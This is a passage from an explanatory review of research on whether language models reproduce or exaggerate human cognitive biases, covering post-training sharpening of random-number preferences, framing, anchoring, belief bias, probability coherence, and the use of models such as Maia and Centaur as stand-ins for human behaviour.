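P(7) = 0.28^3.5 ÷ (0.28^3.5 + 9 × 0.08^3.5) ≈ 0.0116 ÷ (0.0116 + 0.0013) ≈ 0.90.

A power of 2 gives 58%, and a power of about 4.5 gives the 97% reported in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. Sharpening also strengthens avoidance. If one number starts with half the probability of another, a power of 3.5 reduces its probability to 9% of the other's.

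### Whether raters do prefer typical answers

The derivation is correct, so the argument depends on whether α is positive and how large it is. Zhang and colleagues estimated it from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and tested whether the more typical answer got the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 when they measured typicality with the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, and at 0.65 with the base version of GLM 4.5. When two answers differed in typicality by one standard deviation, the more typical one got the higher helpfulness rating about 59% of the time.

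They also examined four other preference datasets with five base models. The preferred answer was the more typical one in 54% to 62% of pairs. They attribute this to human annotators, but GPT-4 made the judgements in one of the four datasets, and another mixes sources.

The evidence supports a modest preference for typical text. Part of this preference may be for better writing, because two equally correct answers can differ in clarity.

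The size of the effect on random numbers is much less certain, so the power of 3.5 in the example is only an illustration. The formula uses the log probability of a whole answer, which is the sum over its tokens, but the researchers estimated α using the average per token. In a 100-token answer, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of 0.0057 on the sum. If β is 0.1, the power is then only 1.06. For a one-token answer, the sum and the average are the same, and the power would be 6.7. But the estimate comes from ratings of ordinary helpful answers, and raters may not care at all whether a random number is typical.

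If post-training only sharpened the base model's probabilities, a high enough temperature should bring back the base model's preferences, because a temperature of 3.5 exactly cancels a power of 3.5. That doesn't seem to happen. West and Potts raised the temperature of the 8-billion-parameter models until their next-token probabilities were at least as spread out as the base model's, but the post-trained models' numbers were still less even than the base model's. Much of the added spread went to tokens that weren't valid answers. Post-training must therefore have done more than raise the base probabilities to a power.

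Typicality can also enter through the reward model, which is trained on people's preferences to predict how they would rate an answer. Developers usually build it from a pretrained language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared reward models built from Llama and Gemma. Those from Llama favoured words about agency, such as achievement and independence, while those from Gemma favoured words about communion, such as warmth and connection. Training on preferences narrowed the gap but did not close it. A base model's biases can thus influence a chatbot both as the starting point for its training and through the reward model that scores its answers.

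### Asking for answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy based on their theory. The user asks for several answers, each with its probability, instead of one. The most typical reply to that request should be a whole distribution of answers, so sharpening does less damage.

They tested this on simulated rolls of a die, measuring the Kullback–Leibler divergence from equal chances, which is 0 for an even spread. Averaged over models, the divergence was 0.926 when they asked for one roll at a time, 0.058 for a plain list and 0.027 for a list with probabilities. Most of the improvement came from asking for several rolls at once. The dice test is also weak evidence of what the model kept from pretraining, because any model that knows a die has six equal sides can write down six equal probabilities.

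A test with US states is more informative because no rule determines how often each should appear. When asked for one state at a time, models kept returning the same few, such as California and Texas. When asked for states with probabilities, Claude 4 Sonnet gave a distribution close to how often each state appears in RedPajama, a public collection of pretraining text (a divergence of 0.12). Apparently, a post-trained model can still describe a broad distribution that it no longer samples from.

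In practice, the prompt may work little better than asking for many answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that it performed about the same or worse. With the original version of the prompt, 100 answers from GPT-4o covered 77.6% of the possible answers to a set of simple questions. An ordinary request for all the answers, placed in the same part of the prompt, covered 76.3%.

### Direction from pretraining, strength from post-training

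When generating random numbers, Llama 3.1 favours 7 even before post-training, and post-training turns a mild preference into a strong one. These results are reasonably consistent with sharpening, which widens the gaps between probabilities without changing their order.

Sharpening can't explain the judgement biases in the same way. In the 2023 experiment, Itzhak and colleagues took each tuned model's most likely text and each base model's most likely answer from a fixed list. Raising probabilities to a power never changes which answer is most likely, so sharpening can't turn a belief-bias score of 0.04 into 0.55. Tuning must have changed which answers were most likely, perhaps by getting the models to do the task at all.

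Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, show how tuning could add to a model's bias without teaching it a new one. They studied models that abandon a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one, for example with "I think the answer is B." In most models, four kinds of hint worked largely through the same few attention heads, components that carry information between parts of the text. These heads were already present after pretraining, and most base models followed hints in plain text. Tuning on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without hints was enough to activate the heads in chat format. The final stage of reinforcement learning made the hints more effective in almost every comparison.

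*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports instead that base models almost never follow such hints. The two papers may disagree because of the prompt format, since a base model can follow a hint in one format and ignore it in another. One base model from Alibaba's Qwen family behaved differently from the rest. The paper notes that Alibaba used earlier instruction-following models to filter the pretraining data for Qwen2.5 and write some of it. Such a model has learned partly from text written by other models, so its biases may have come from people only indirectly.

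*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) gives the fullest comparison of stages. It tested four public versions of Olmo-3-7B, a newer model in the OLMo family. Total bias, as the paper measures it, rose from 35.8% after instruction tuning to 46.2% after DPO and 51.5% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The component the paper calls deep bias stayed close to its pretrained level throughout, while the shallow component kept growing. The final stage rewards answers that can be checked, such as solutions to math problems, rather than answers that raters like. Raters' preference for typical text is therefore unlikely to explain the last increase.

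## Other biases, and explanations other than imitation

If models copy human errors in general, they should show most of the human biases that psychologists have described, and in the same direction. GPT-3 did so on many tests. Newer models show these biases much less consistently, and the remaining similarity to people could have causes other than imitation.

### One item for each of four biases

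For anchoring, the item is the benchmark question about testing equipment, with its arbitrary 74%.

In the classic framing item, a disease threatens 600 people, and the reader chooses between a health programme with a certain outcome and a riskier one. The certain programme is described either as saving 200 people or as letting 400 die, which is the same outcome. *CogBias* explains that people avoid risk when a description concerns gains and seek it when it concerns losses. They therefore tend to choose the certain programme when it is described as saving 200 people, and the riskier one when the certain programme is described as letting 400 die.

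A loss-aversion item offers a gamble that pays off on average, such as a coin toss that wins $150 or loses $100. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) counts refusing the gamble because of the possible loss as biased. This is a strict standard, because a cautious person could refuse without giving losses any special weight.

*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) illustrates belief bias with two arguments of the same form. In one, all flowers need water and roses need water, so roses are flowers. In the other, all insects need oxygen and mice need oxygen, so mice are insects. Neither conclusion follows from its premises, but someone with a belief bias accepts the first argument because its conclusion is believable, and rejects the second.

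### Early tests on GPT-3 and ChatGPT

Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave GPT-3 twelve short problems, most of them from well-known psychology experiments. It answered six correctly, and its other six answers were all mistakes people commonly make. For example, it judged that a woman called Linda, described as outspoken, bright and politically active, was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

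GPT-3 may have memorized some of its correct answers. Binz and Schulz warn that its training text probably included these problems or similar ones. In one problem, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the task is to choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people choose A and 4. The right choice is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks the rule. GPT-3 chose A and 7, but when the researchers listed the same cards as 4, 7, A and K, it chose A and K.

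They also tested GPT-3 for six biases that Kahneman and Tversky had found in people's choices between gambles. It showed three of them, including framing and the certainty effect, so even in 2022 its likeness to people was only partial.

*Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022) used 150 new puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer, to avoid the famous wordings. In one, a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. The tempting price for the camera is $0.40, but the correct one is $0.20.

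| | Correct | Tempting error | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |

Smaller and older models rarely gave the tempting wrong answer, mainly because they hardly understood the puzzles. GPT-1, for example, answered one of them with "a lot". Models began making the human error once they could follow the question, and made it less often once they could solve it.

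ChatGPT usually wrote out its working, but this explains only part of the improvement. When told to give only the answer, GPT-3.5 scored about the same and GPT-4 scored about seven points lower. ChatGPT may have learned this type of puzzle in training. The older text-davinci-003 went from 2% to 92% correct on one of the three puzzle types after just two solved examples in the prompt. Near-perfect scores on these puzzles are therefore weak evidence of better judgement elsewhere.

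### Belief bias

The evidence for a human-like error is stronger for belief bias. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) wrote new arguments and gave them to people and to models including Chinchilla, PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. People and all the models were more accurate when the logically correct answer agreed with common belief. Arguments that people found hard also tended to be hard for models, even among arguments of the same kind, and models were less confident on arguments that took people longer.

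Lampinen and colleagues found no consistent difference in belief bias between base models and instruction-tuned ones, but Itzhak and colleagues had found almost no belief bias in base models and a lot after tuning. The scoring may explain the disagreement. Lampinen and colleagues compared the probabilities of the possible answers, after correcting for how likely the model was to give each answer anyway. This can reveal a preference in a base model that does not follow instructions well. If the scoring is the reason, at least some belief bias is already there after pretraining.

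Poddar and colleagues tested 14 newer models on 160 arguments. They measured belief bias as a model's accuracy when logic and belief agree minus its accuracy when they conflict. Twelve models scored above zero, and the average was 10.8 percentage points. The best reasoners scored below 2 points, and one weak model scored 46.9.

However, these scores reflect more than the effect of belief. Half of the arguments use invented words such as "blargs" and "zimons", and the scoring groups their conclusions with the unbelievable ones. A model that rejects unfamiliar arguments too readily would get a positive score even if its beliefs had no effect, while accepting them too readily would lower the score.

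### Newer models and the human direction

Kraishan reused 30 benchmark items, five for each of six biases, and made 12,350 calls to seven models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen families. In the table, a positive score is a shift in the direction of the human bias, as a share of the answer scale. The last column shows whether the average passed a statistical test that counts only the five items as independent evidence.

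| Bias | Average score | 95% interval | Passed the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.16 | 0.11 to 0.22 | Yes |
| Availability (judging by how easily examples come to mind) | −0.04 | −0.07 to 0.01 | No |
| Escalation of commitment (persisting because of past investment) | −0.07 | −0.12 to −0.03 | No |
| Confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes) | −0.14 | −0.25 to −0.04 | No |
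| Framing | −0.34 | −0.40 to −0.25 | Yes |
| Loss aversion | −0.59 | −0.91 to 0.03 | No |

Only anchoring went in the human direction. Its score means that the irrelevant number moved the answer by about 16 points on a scale from 0% to 100%. Framing, escalation, confirmation bias and loss aversion leaned the other way in all seven models, but only the framing result is reliable across items. Having only five items per bias is a serious limit, because repeating an item makes its score more precise but doesn't show how models would respond to a different item.

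Kraishan suggests that training models to give rational-sounding answers may have pushed them past a neutral score. But the loss-aversion result may not be an error. He notes that someone who simply maximised average winnings would produce the same reversal on these items. In that case, zero is the wrong standard, and a strongly negative score could be good judgement.

A scoring error could also explain the framing result. The benchmark reverses the answer scale in some items, and a mistake in undoing that reversal would flip the sign of the result for every model. Kraishan reports that he followed the benchmark's settings, but he tested none of the older models that Malberg and colleagues had used, so he had no known results to check his own against.

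The larger studies mostly found human-like errors. Malberg and colleagues reported that the older models they tested shifted in the human direction on many biases. Kraishan also cites a study by Knipper and colleagues, who tested eight biases and found answers consistent with them in 18% to 57% of cases. Two reasoning models in that study resisted framing better than other models, which partly fits Kraishan's result.

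*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, by Buchanan and Foster (2026), finds a clearer similarity between models and people in their attitudes to risk. Twelve models chose between investments, for example one with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with 12% and 20%. Every model was averse to risk, as most people are. But risk aversion is a preference, not necessarily a bias, and a model can be risk-averse without giving losses more weight than gains.

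### Imitation, or the same lesson from the world

The case for imitation is strongest where models match people in detail. Lampinen and colleagues found an item-by-item match, which is much less likely to occur by accident than a bias in the same direction. But on a version of the card problem in the same study, models chose different wrong cards from people, although the exact pattern depended on how the researchers scored the answers.

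Lampinen and colleagues offer two accounts of how training could produce belief bias. A model may copy bad inferences from human writing, or it may learn, as people do, that believable conclusions are usually true. Because most text describes a familiar world, favouring believable statements usually leads to correct predictions. A model could therefore learn the same shortcut as people without copying their mistakes.

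Anchoring could arise in a similar way. In ordinary writing, a number in one sentence is often relevant to a number in the next, and a model that learned this would be misled by an arbitrary 74%. Anchoring was the only bias in Kraishan's study that reliably went in the human direction, but this explanation would make it uncertain whether models copied it from human errors.

### Shared limits

Another explanation is that anything that judges from limited information will make similar mistakes. Lieder and Griffiths argue that many human biases come from making good use of limited time and computation. For example, someone who estimates by adjusting a starting number may sensibly stop early, which leaves the estimate too close to that number. *Why we need biased AI* (2022) points out that these limits come from human biology and short human lives, and contrasts them with the theoretically unlimited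 rationality of machines. Real models also have limits, but different ones, such as finite training data and a fixed amount of computation per token.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, worked out a version for probabilities. In their account, a person imagines N cases, counts how many fit, and combines the count with a prior expectation that pulls the answer towards one half:

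average judgement = (N × θ + β) ÷ (N + 2β).

Here θ is the underlying probability and β is the strength of the pull. With N = 10 and β = 1, a probability of 0.05 becomes 0.125 and one of 0.9 becomes 0.83.

These small shifts make judgements contradict each other. Suppose that the probability of rain is 0.4, the probability of cold without rain is 0.2, and the probability of rain or cold is therefore 0.6. The formula turns these into 0.417, 0.250 and 0.583. The first two should add up to the third, but they exceed it by

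β ÷ (N + 2β) = 1 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.083.

The excess is 0.5 if N is 0 and about 0.01 if N is 100. Other combinations of judgements should give twice the excess or none, depending on how many terms are added and how many are subtracted.

Zhu and Griffiths tested these predictions on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2, using 24 pairs of events such as rainy and cold weather in England. All four models deviated in the same pattern as people, and the larger ones deviated less. When the researchers repeated a question, answers near 0.5 varied more than answers near 0 or 1, as people's answers do.

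However, this pattern could have several causes. A source that answered 0.5 to every question would produce the same pattern of contradictions. A rival theory, in which people count correctly but with random errors, also fits the models' answers. And a model trained on human text could learn to give moderate probabilities because people write them. It is also unclear what N would be for a language model, which may not imagine any cases before it answers.

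Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, ran a related test on seven newer models. One kind of item describes a news source's record and asks, in separate conversations, how likely a claim is, how likely the source is to be careful, and how likely the claim is if the source is careful or careless. If the source is careful with a probability of 0.8, and the claim has a probability of 0.9 in that case and 0.3 otherwise, the direct answer should be

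0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78.

On average, GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed by only 1.5 percentage points from the values its other answers implied, and Claude Opus 5.5's differed by 1.9. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies, which persisted when Potash reworded the questions.

Zhu and Griffiths's formula also predicts that whether the direct answer to such an item is higher or lower than the separate answers combined should depend on the item, but not on the model. With N = 10 and β = 1, the formula turns a probability of 0.78 into a direct answer of 0.73, while the separate answers combine to 0.71. If the probability that the source is careful is only 0.2, the direct answer is 0.43 and the combined one is 0.46. On one group of items, which described the evidence in words, DeepSeek's direct answers were too high relative to its other answers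 and Gemini's were too low. The models may have interpreted the words differently, so this doesn't refute the formula, but it is evidence against a single error that all models share.

### Artefacts of the test

A bias score may also result from how the question is written. A model can choose an option because of its position in the list, react to a particular word, or repeat an answer it has learned for a famous problem. The score would then be weak evidence of how the model judges the subject of the question.

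Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, found that recognising a famous puzzle can also hide a model's errors. They tested eight models, each with and without written-out reasoning. The models did almost perfectly on nearly all the famous probability puzzles, but their performance fell by more than 20% on average when the researchers disguised the puzzles. Some models recognised the originals anyway, so the real effect may be larger.

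An altered version of the Monty Hall problem shows how a learned answer can mislead. In the usual problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a sheep, and the contestant should switch to the remaining door for a better chance at the car. In the altered version, the contestant wants a "golden sheep" that the host can't tell from the ordinary one. The host randomly opens one of the unpicked doors that hide a sheep, revealing the ordinary one.

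Suppose the game is played 600 times and the contestant first picks each prize 200 times. If the contestant picks the golden sheep, the host always reveals the ordinary one. If the contestant picks the ordinary sheep, the host always reveals the golden one. If the contestant picks the car, the host reveals the ordinary sheep in about 100 of the 200 games. The host therefore reveals the ordinary sheep in about 300 games, and the contestant already has the golden sheep in 200 of them. The contestant should keep the first door, but several models answered "switch".

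That answer is wrong, but it differs from the usual human intuition, since most people see no reason to switch in the original problem. The models seem to have copied the textbook correction of that error and applied it to a problem where it doesn't hold.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations can be true together, but they make different predictions about what should happen when researchers change the training or the test.

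| Change | Imitation | Shared limits | Artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on text without human judgements | The bias disappears | The bias remains | The score changes if the model no longer recognises the items |
| Translate the prompt | The bias follows speakers of that language | Little changes | The score can change in any direction |
| Reorder the options | The answers change as people's would | Little changes | The answers follow position |
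| Reword or disguise the item | Errors remain where people would make them | Errors remain | Errors appear or vanish |
| Use a more capable model or more reasoning | Errors need not shrink | Errors shrink | No clear prediction |

### Changing the training text

In *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) trained a model with about 10 million parameters on a million equations and no human writing. The equations were of the kind needed to calculate a gamble's average value, such as 0.5*100=+50. The researchers then gave the model calculations for choices that people had faced, and tested how well its internal numbers could predict what people chose. The table gives the share of the variation in people's choices that those numbers explained.

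| Training | Gambles, larger dataset | Gambles, smaller dataset | Delayed rewards, smaller dataset | Delayed rewards, larger dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers with realistic frequencies | 70.8% | 65.5% | 67.8% | 95.5% |
| Evenly spread numbers | 69.3% | 63.2% | 64.0% | 96.1% |
| Realistic numbers, half the answers given a random wrong sign | 61.4% | 33.8% | 60.7% | 80.1% |
| None | 21.0% | 28.4% | 10.8% | 21.1% |

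Zhu and colleagues suggest that human-like biases could come from numerical reasoning, without any human language. Their results are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because the model never made a choice. The researchers fitted its internal numbers to people's choices. Since people often choose the more valuable option, accurate calculations would help predict their choices even if the model had no bias. Realistic frequencies, which might have explained a human-like distortion, improved the fit by at most 3.8 points and slightly reduced it on one dataset. Those frequencies also came from human activity, including the phrases people use for probabilities.

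Other experiments show that training can change a model's preferences. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned an open model towards chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices matched the targets closely. Limited computation alone does not easily explain this result. The swapped-dataset experiment showed that biases partly follow the base model, but both of its base models had learned from human text. Lampinen and colleagues proposed a more direct test, in which researchers would change features of the training data and check which ones produce belief bias.

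### Changing the language

If models get their biases by imitating people, a model answering in Chinese should resemble Chinese speakers. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) compared the risk attitudes of real survey respondents with those that GPT-4o and o1-mini simulated. In every case, the simulated attitudes were further from the real ones with Chinese prompts than with English prompts. The paper attributes this to training text that is mostly English. With that explanation, the result is still consistent with imitation, but only if a model can imitate some groups badly.

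The changes can also be far too large to reflect cultural differences. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) measured how much money models would accept for an inconvenience such as a delay. Changing the prompt from English to another language nearly always raised the amount, in some cases about a hundredfold. Mixtral accepted between €1 and €10 in English, but refused anything under €1,000 in Dutch and Chinese. Dutch speakers can hardly value their time that differently from English speakers, and the amounts did not follow the cost of living. The increase looks more like an artefact, as do some of the language differences in favourite numbers.

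*Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023) tested framing by having GPT-3.5 rate a medicine from 1 to 7. The model gave 5 in all 11 trials with a positive description and 4 in all 11 with a negative one, while people averaged 5.2 and 4.6. The model's gap of 1 point is larger than the human gap of 0.6, but 1 point is the smallest possible difference between two whole-number ratings.

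The paper also cites research in which the framing effect seems to disappear when people read the problem in a foreign language. This is usually attributed to emotional distance, but the paper suggests that people may instead have weaker associations with foreign words. If a model's framing effect comes from associations in text, it should be smaller in languages with little training text. An effect caused by a computational limit that models share with people should not vary with language in that way.

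### Adding size and reasoning

Larger models gave more coherent probabilities in Zhu and Griffiths's study, and the best reasoners had the least belief bias in Poddar and colleagues' study. Both results are consistent with biases that come from limits that models share with people, but better training on problems with known answers could also explain them.

Researchers can test the explanations better by varying how much a model reasons, because they can do this without changing the model. Extra reasoning helps with puzzles that have a right answer. When Hagendorff and colleagues told text-davinci-003 to use algebra, the share of its answers that were wrong in the tempting way fell from 80% to 29%, although many of its new answers were wrong in other ways. Nearly all the models in Avena and colleagues' study also did better on counterintuitive puzzles when they wrote out their reasoning.

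For judgements such as anchoring, Kraishan found no reliable benefit from reasoning. Reasoning models had shifts 0.03 larger on average than comparable models without reasoning, but this could be chance. The amount of reasoning varied little. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 used only 620 on average, and GPT-5.1 used about 118. Telling models to restate every number in the prompt lowered anchoring on all five items, but only by 0.015 on average, less than a tenth of the effect.

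Potash also found that models that reasoned longer did not give more coherent answers. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 used 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer, while several less coherent models used thousands. Too little reasoning is therefore unlikely to explain all of these errors.

### Changing the order and the wording

The order of options clearly affected some models. GPT-3's card choices changed with the order of the cards, and Buchanan and Foster found that changing an investment's position could change how strongly a model preferred it. Adding a clearly worse third investment could also change the strength of preference between the other two. The models still ranked investments consistently, so these effects changed their choices mainly when two options were nearly equal in value.

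Sensitivity to irrelevant options doesn't rule out imitation, because people show it too, as in the decoy effect. The test for imitation is whether models and people change their answers in the same direction when these options are added. Buchanan and Foster had no human participants, so their results can't show whether they do.

Removing familiar words gives similarly ambiguous results. *Meaningless is better* (2024) reports that models reasoned better after researchers replaced words likely to trigger a bias with meaningless identifiers. This suggests the words caused some of the errors, but the models could have learned the associations behind those errors by copying people, by learning what is usually true, or from the test items themselves.

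Potash asked models some questions in three wordings to estimate how much of their inconsistency varied with the wording and how much persisted. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average inconsistency, 0.26 on a log-odds scale. Most of GLM's inconsistency varied with the wording, so averaging several answers would reduce it. Gemini's persistent inconsistency was more than twice as large as GLM's, and asking again would not remove it. In all seven models, the variation between wordings was larger than the persistent part, although some of that variation may have been random. A study that uses only one wording per question can't separate the two.

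## Where human-like bias is useful

A human-like bias helps when the right answer to a task depends on what people do or expect. For example, a program that guesses which number a person will say needs to allow for people's preference for 7, though the same preference would bias a lottery draw. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020), a study of chess, describes such a task as taking "fidelity to human output as the target".

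### A game of matching numbers

A small game shows what the bias can be worth. Two players each name a number from 1 to 10 without talking, and both win if they name the same one. Suppose one of them is a person who says 7 with a probability of 0.28 and each other number with a probability of 0.08. If the other player says 7 with a probability of q, the chance of a match is

0.28q + 0.08(1 − q) = 0.08 + 0.20q.

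| Other player | Probability of 7 | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| Picks evenly | 0.10 | 10% |
| Has the same habits as the person | 0.28 | 13.6% |
| Says 7 nine times in ten | 0.90 | 26% |
| Always says 7 | 1.00 | 28% |

The unbiased player does worst. A player who copies people exactly gains only 3.6 points, and the best strategy is to prefer 7 much more strongly than people do. Amplifying the human bias helps here, but it would be a serious disadvantage against an opponent who wins by guessing the player's number.

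The 28% might not hold in a real game, because it comes from people who said the first number that came to mind. Someone trying to match a partner would also think about what the partner was likely to say.

### Chess opponents that make human mistakes

Chess programs have been stronger than any person since about 2005, so most people need a weaker opponent. Chess sites usually provide one by limiting how many moves ahead the program searches. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested whether this makes a program's moves more human. They grouped games from Lichess, a free chess site, into nine bands by the players' ratings, from 1100 to 1900. For each band, they measured how often a program chose the move the person had played.

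The 2020 paper "Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior" tested Stockfish, the leading chess program at the time, and Leela, which learned by playing against itself. It also introduced Maia, a program made by training a network like Leela's to predict people's next moves instead of the best moves. Maia had nine versions, each trained on 12 million games from one rating band.

| Program | Highest share of moves matched | Rating band where this happened |
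|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, shallowest search | 39.1% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, deepest search tested | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Leela, strongest version tested | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Maia, trained on 1100-rated players | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia, trained on 1500-rated players | 52.2% | 1700 |
| Maia, trained on 1900-rated players | 52.9% | 1900 |

The strongest versions of the chess engine Stockfish predicted human moves better than its weakened versions did at almost every level of player, so the weakened versions mostly made different mistakes from weak players. Each version of Maia predicted moves best for players near the level it had learned from. Letting Maia search ahead, which is essential for strong chess, lowered its prediction accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points.

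Maia also predicted blunders better than Leela did, though all the programs predicted bad moves less accurately than good ones. A coach could use such predictions to warn a player about positions where people of the same level tend to make mistakes. *Maia-2* (2024) replaces the separate versions with one model that accounts for both players' ratings, partly to guide the design of learning tools.

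Even a good predictor of human moves can be a poor imitation of a human player. Maia plays the move it considers most likely. Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the right move, and the other 60% divide evenly among five different mistakes. Each mistake then has a probability of 12%, so Maia always plays the right move, although most people get it wrong. If it drew its move at random from those probabilities, it would err as often as people do, but it would match a given person only

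0.40² + 5 × 0.12² ≈ 23%

of the time instead of 40%.

### Stand-ins for people in experiments

The same difference between predicting people and behaving like them is central to the dispute about Centaur, a model that Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They wanted a model that could predict and simulate people's behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. Psychologists could then try a new experiment on the model before recruiting participants.

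Binz and colleagues wrote out the data from 160 psychology experiments as text to create Psych-101, which contains about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. They fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on it, computing the loss only on the words that recorded people's choices. The pretraining derivation therefore still applies, but the model now learns to match human decisions, including the biased ones.

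Centaur was tested on a tenth of the participants in each experiment, whose data had been held back from training. It predicted each of a person's choices from their earlier ones. The last column of the table is e^(−loss), where loss is the average over these predictions. This gives the typical probability Centaur assigned to the choice the person made.

| Model | Average loss (nats) | Typical probability of the person's actual choice |
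|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.44 | 64% |
| Psychologists' models for each task | 0.56 | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 without the extra training | 0.58 | 56% |

Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one experiment. It also predicted people's choices well when an experiment's story was changed. Psych-101 included a task about spaceships searching for treasure, but not a version of it about magic carpets. On the magic carpet version, Centaur had a lower loss than Llama (0.51 against 0.63).

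The comparison somewhat favours Centaur. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) note in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that psychologists usually fit their models to one participant at a time, which this test did not allow. Their main objection, though, is that predicting the next choice is much easier than behaving like a participant for a whole experiment.

They illustrate this with a task in which a participant repeatedly chooses between two slot machines. One pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after 50 rounds the payout rates swap. Suppose a person plays 100 rounds and changes machines once. A program that always predicts that the person will repeat their last choice is right 98 times out of 99, but if it plays the game itself, it never changes machines, even after the payout rates swap.

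Centaur had a milder form of this problem. It predicted choices in the task better than Llama did, but when it played alone, with its own earlier choices in the prompt, it responded to the swap more weakly than Llama. In some runs it kept choosing the old machine. The size of the gap is hard to interpret because the choices Centaur had to match came from a simple learning formula, not people. Still, people normally change machines within several rounds of a swap, so the runs in which Centaur kept choosing the old one were clearly not human-like.

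Another task, which does use human data, has participants choose between two machines either once or six times, after four practice rounds. With six choices ahead, people more often try the machine that looks worse, because they can still use what they learn. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur explored about as much as people and earned a similar average reward (54.1 against 52.8). Namazova and colleagues looked at how choices changed from round to round and found that Centaur did not reproduce the effect of having more choices left. Both results could be right, since players can earn similar rewards in different ways.

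Centaur also made many more errors than people on a card-sorting test that was not in its training data. It more often kept using an old rule, and more often dropped the right one.

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found larger differences between Centaur and people. According to a press report quoted in ArnoldIT's *the human mind in software it is alive* (2025), Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually recall about seven. Psych-101 includes a digit-span task, so Centaur's training data included examples of the human limit.

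Other critics object to Centaur as a theory of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur proposes no mechanism of thought and would probably fit any data with regularities, human or not. This objection matters less when Centaur is used as a stand-in for human participants. Namazova and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is useful to biologists without modelling how proteins fold. A stand-in could likewise be useful without modelling how people think, as long as it behaves like a participant.

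### Ordinary chatbots as stand-ins

An ordinary chatbot would be a cheaper stand-in because it needs no special training. *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea with a little-known game. Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20. Asking for 20 guarantees 20, but if the other player asks for 20, asking for 19 pays 39. If the other player anticipates this and asks for 19, asking for 18 pays 38, and so on.

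Eight models available in early 2024 each gave 1,000 answers in separate conversations, which were compared with the answers of 108 people in an earlier experiment. People typically asked for 17. GPT-4 and most of the other advanced models asked for 19 or 20, while GPT-3.5's answers varied more than people's. Anyone who planned a strategy from GPT-4's answers would ask for 18 or 19, but getting the bonus against a typical person requires asking for 16.

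Researchers usually want to know how people respond to a change, and the models did poorly at this as well. In one variant, asking for 20 also earns the bonus if the other player asks for 11. People choose 19 more often in this variant, but GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did not change their answers, and GPT-3.5 moved towards 12.

Gao and colleagues tried several remedies. Giving the models the age, income, religion and other details of 143 real people made the answers neither more varied nor more human. When the prompt included three sample answers, the models mostly copied them. Centaur gave varied answers, but their distribution still differed from people's. Only GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on the original participants' answers and reasons, produced a distribution that did not differ significantly from the human one. This is of little practical use, because a researcher who already has the human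 answers doesn't need to simulate them.

The models may have looked more human in earlier studies because they had memorised the experiments. When asked for a game's instructions, they correctly gave those of the "beauty contest", a famous game that tests similar reasoning, 75% to 100% of the time, but almost never those of the shekel game.

### When exaggeration spoils a simulation

A model that errs in the same direction as people can still mislead a researcher if it errs too strongly, as post-trained models often do when picking random numbers. Suppose that, when asked to pick one of ten numbers at random, 90% of simulated participants say 7, where 28% of people would. Chance would produce 10%, so the simulation shows a bias of 80 percentage points instead of 18, which is more than four times too large.

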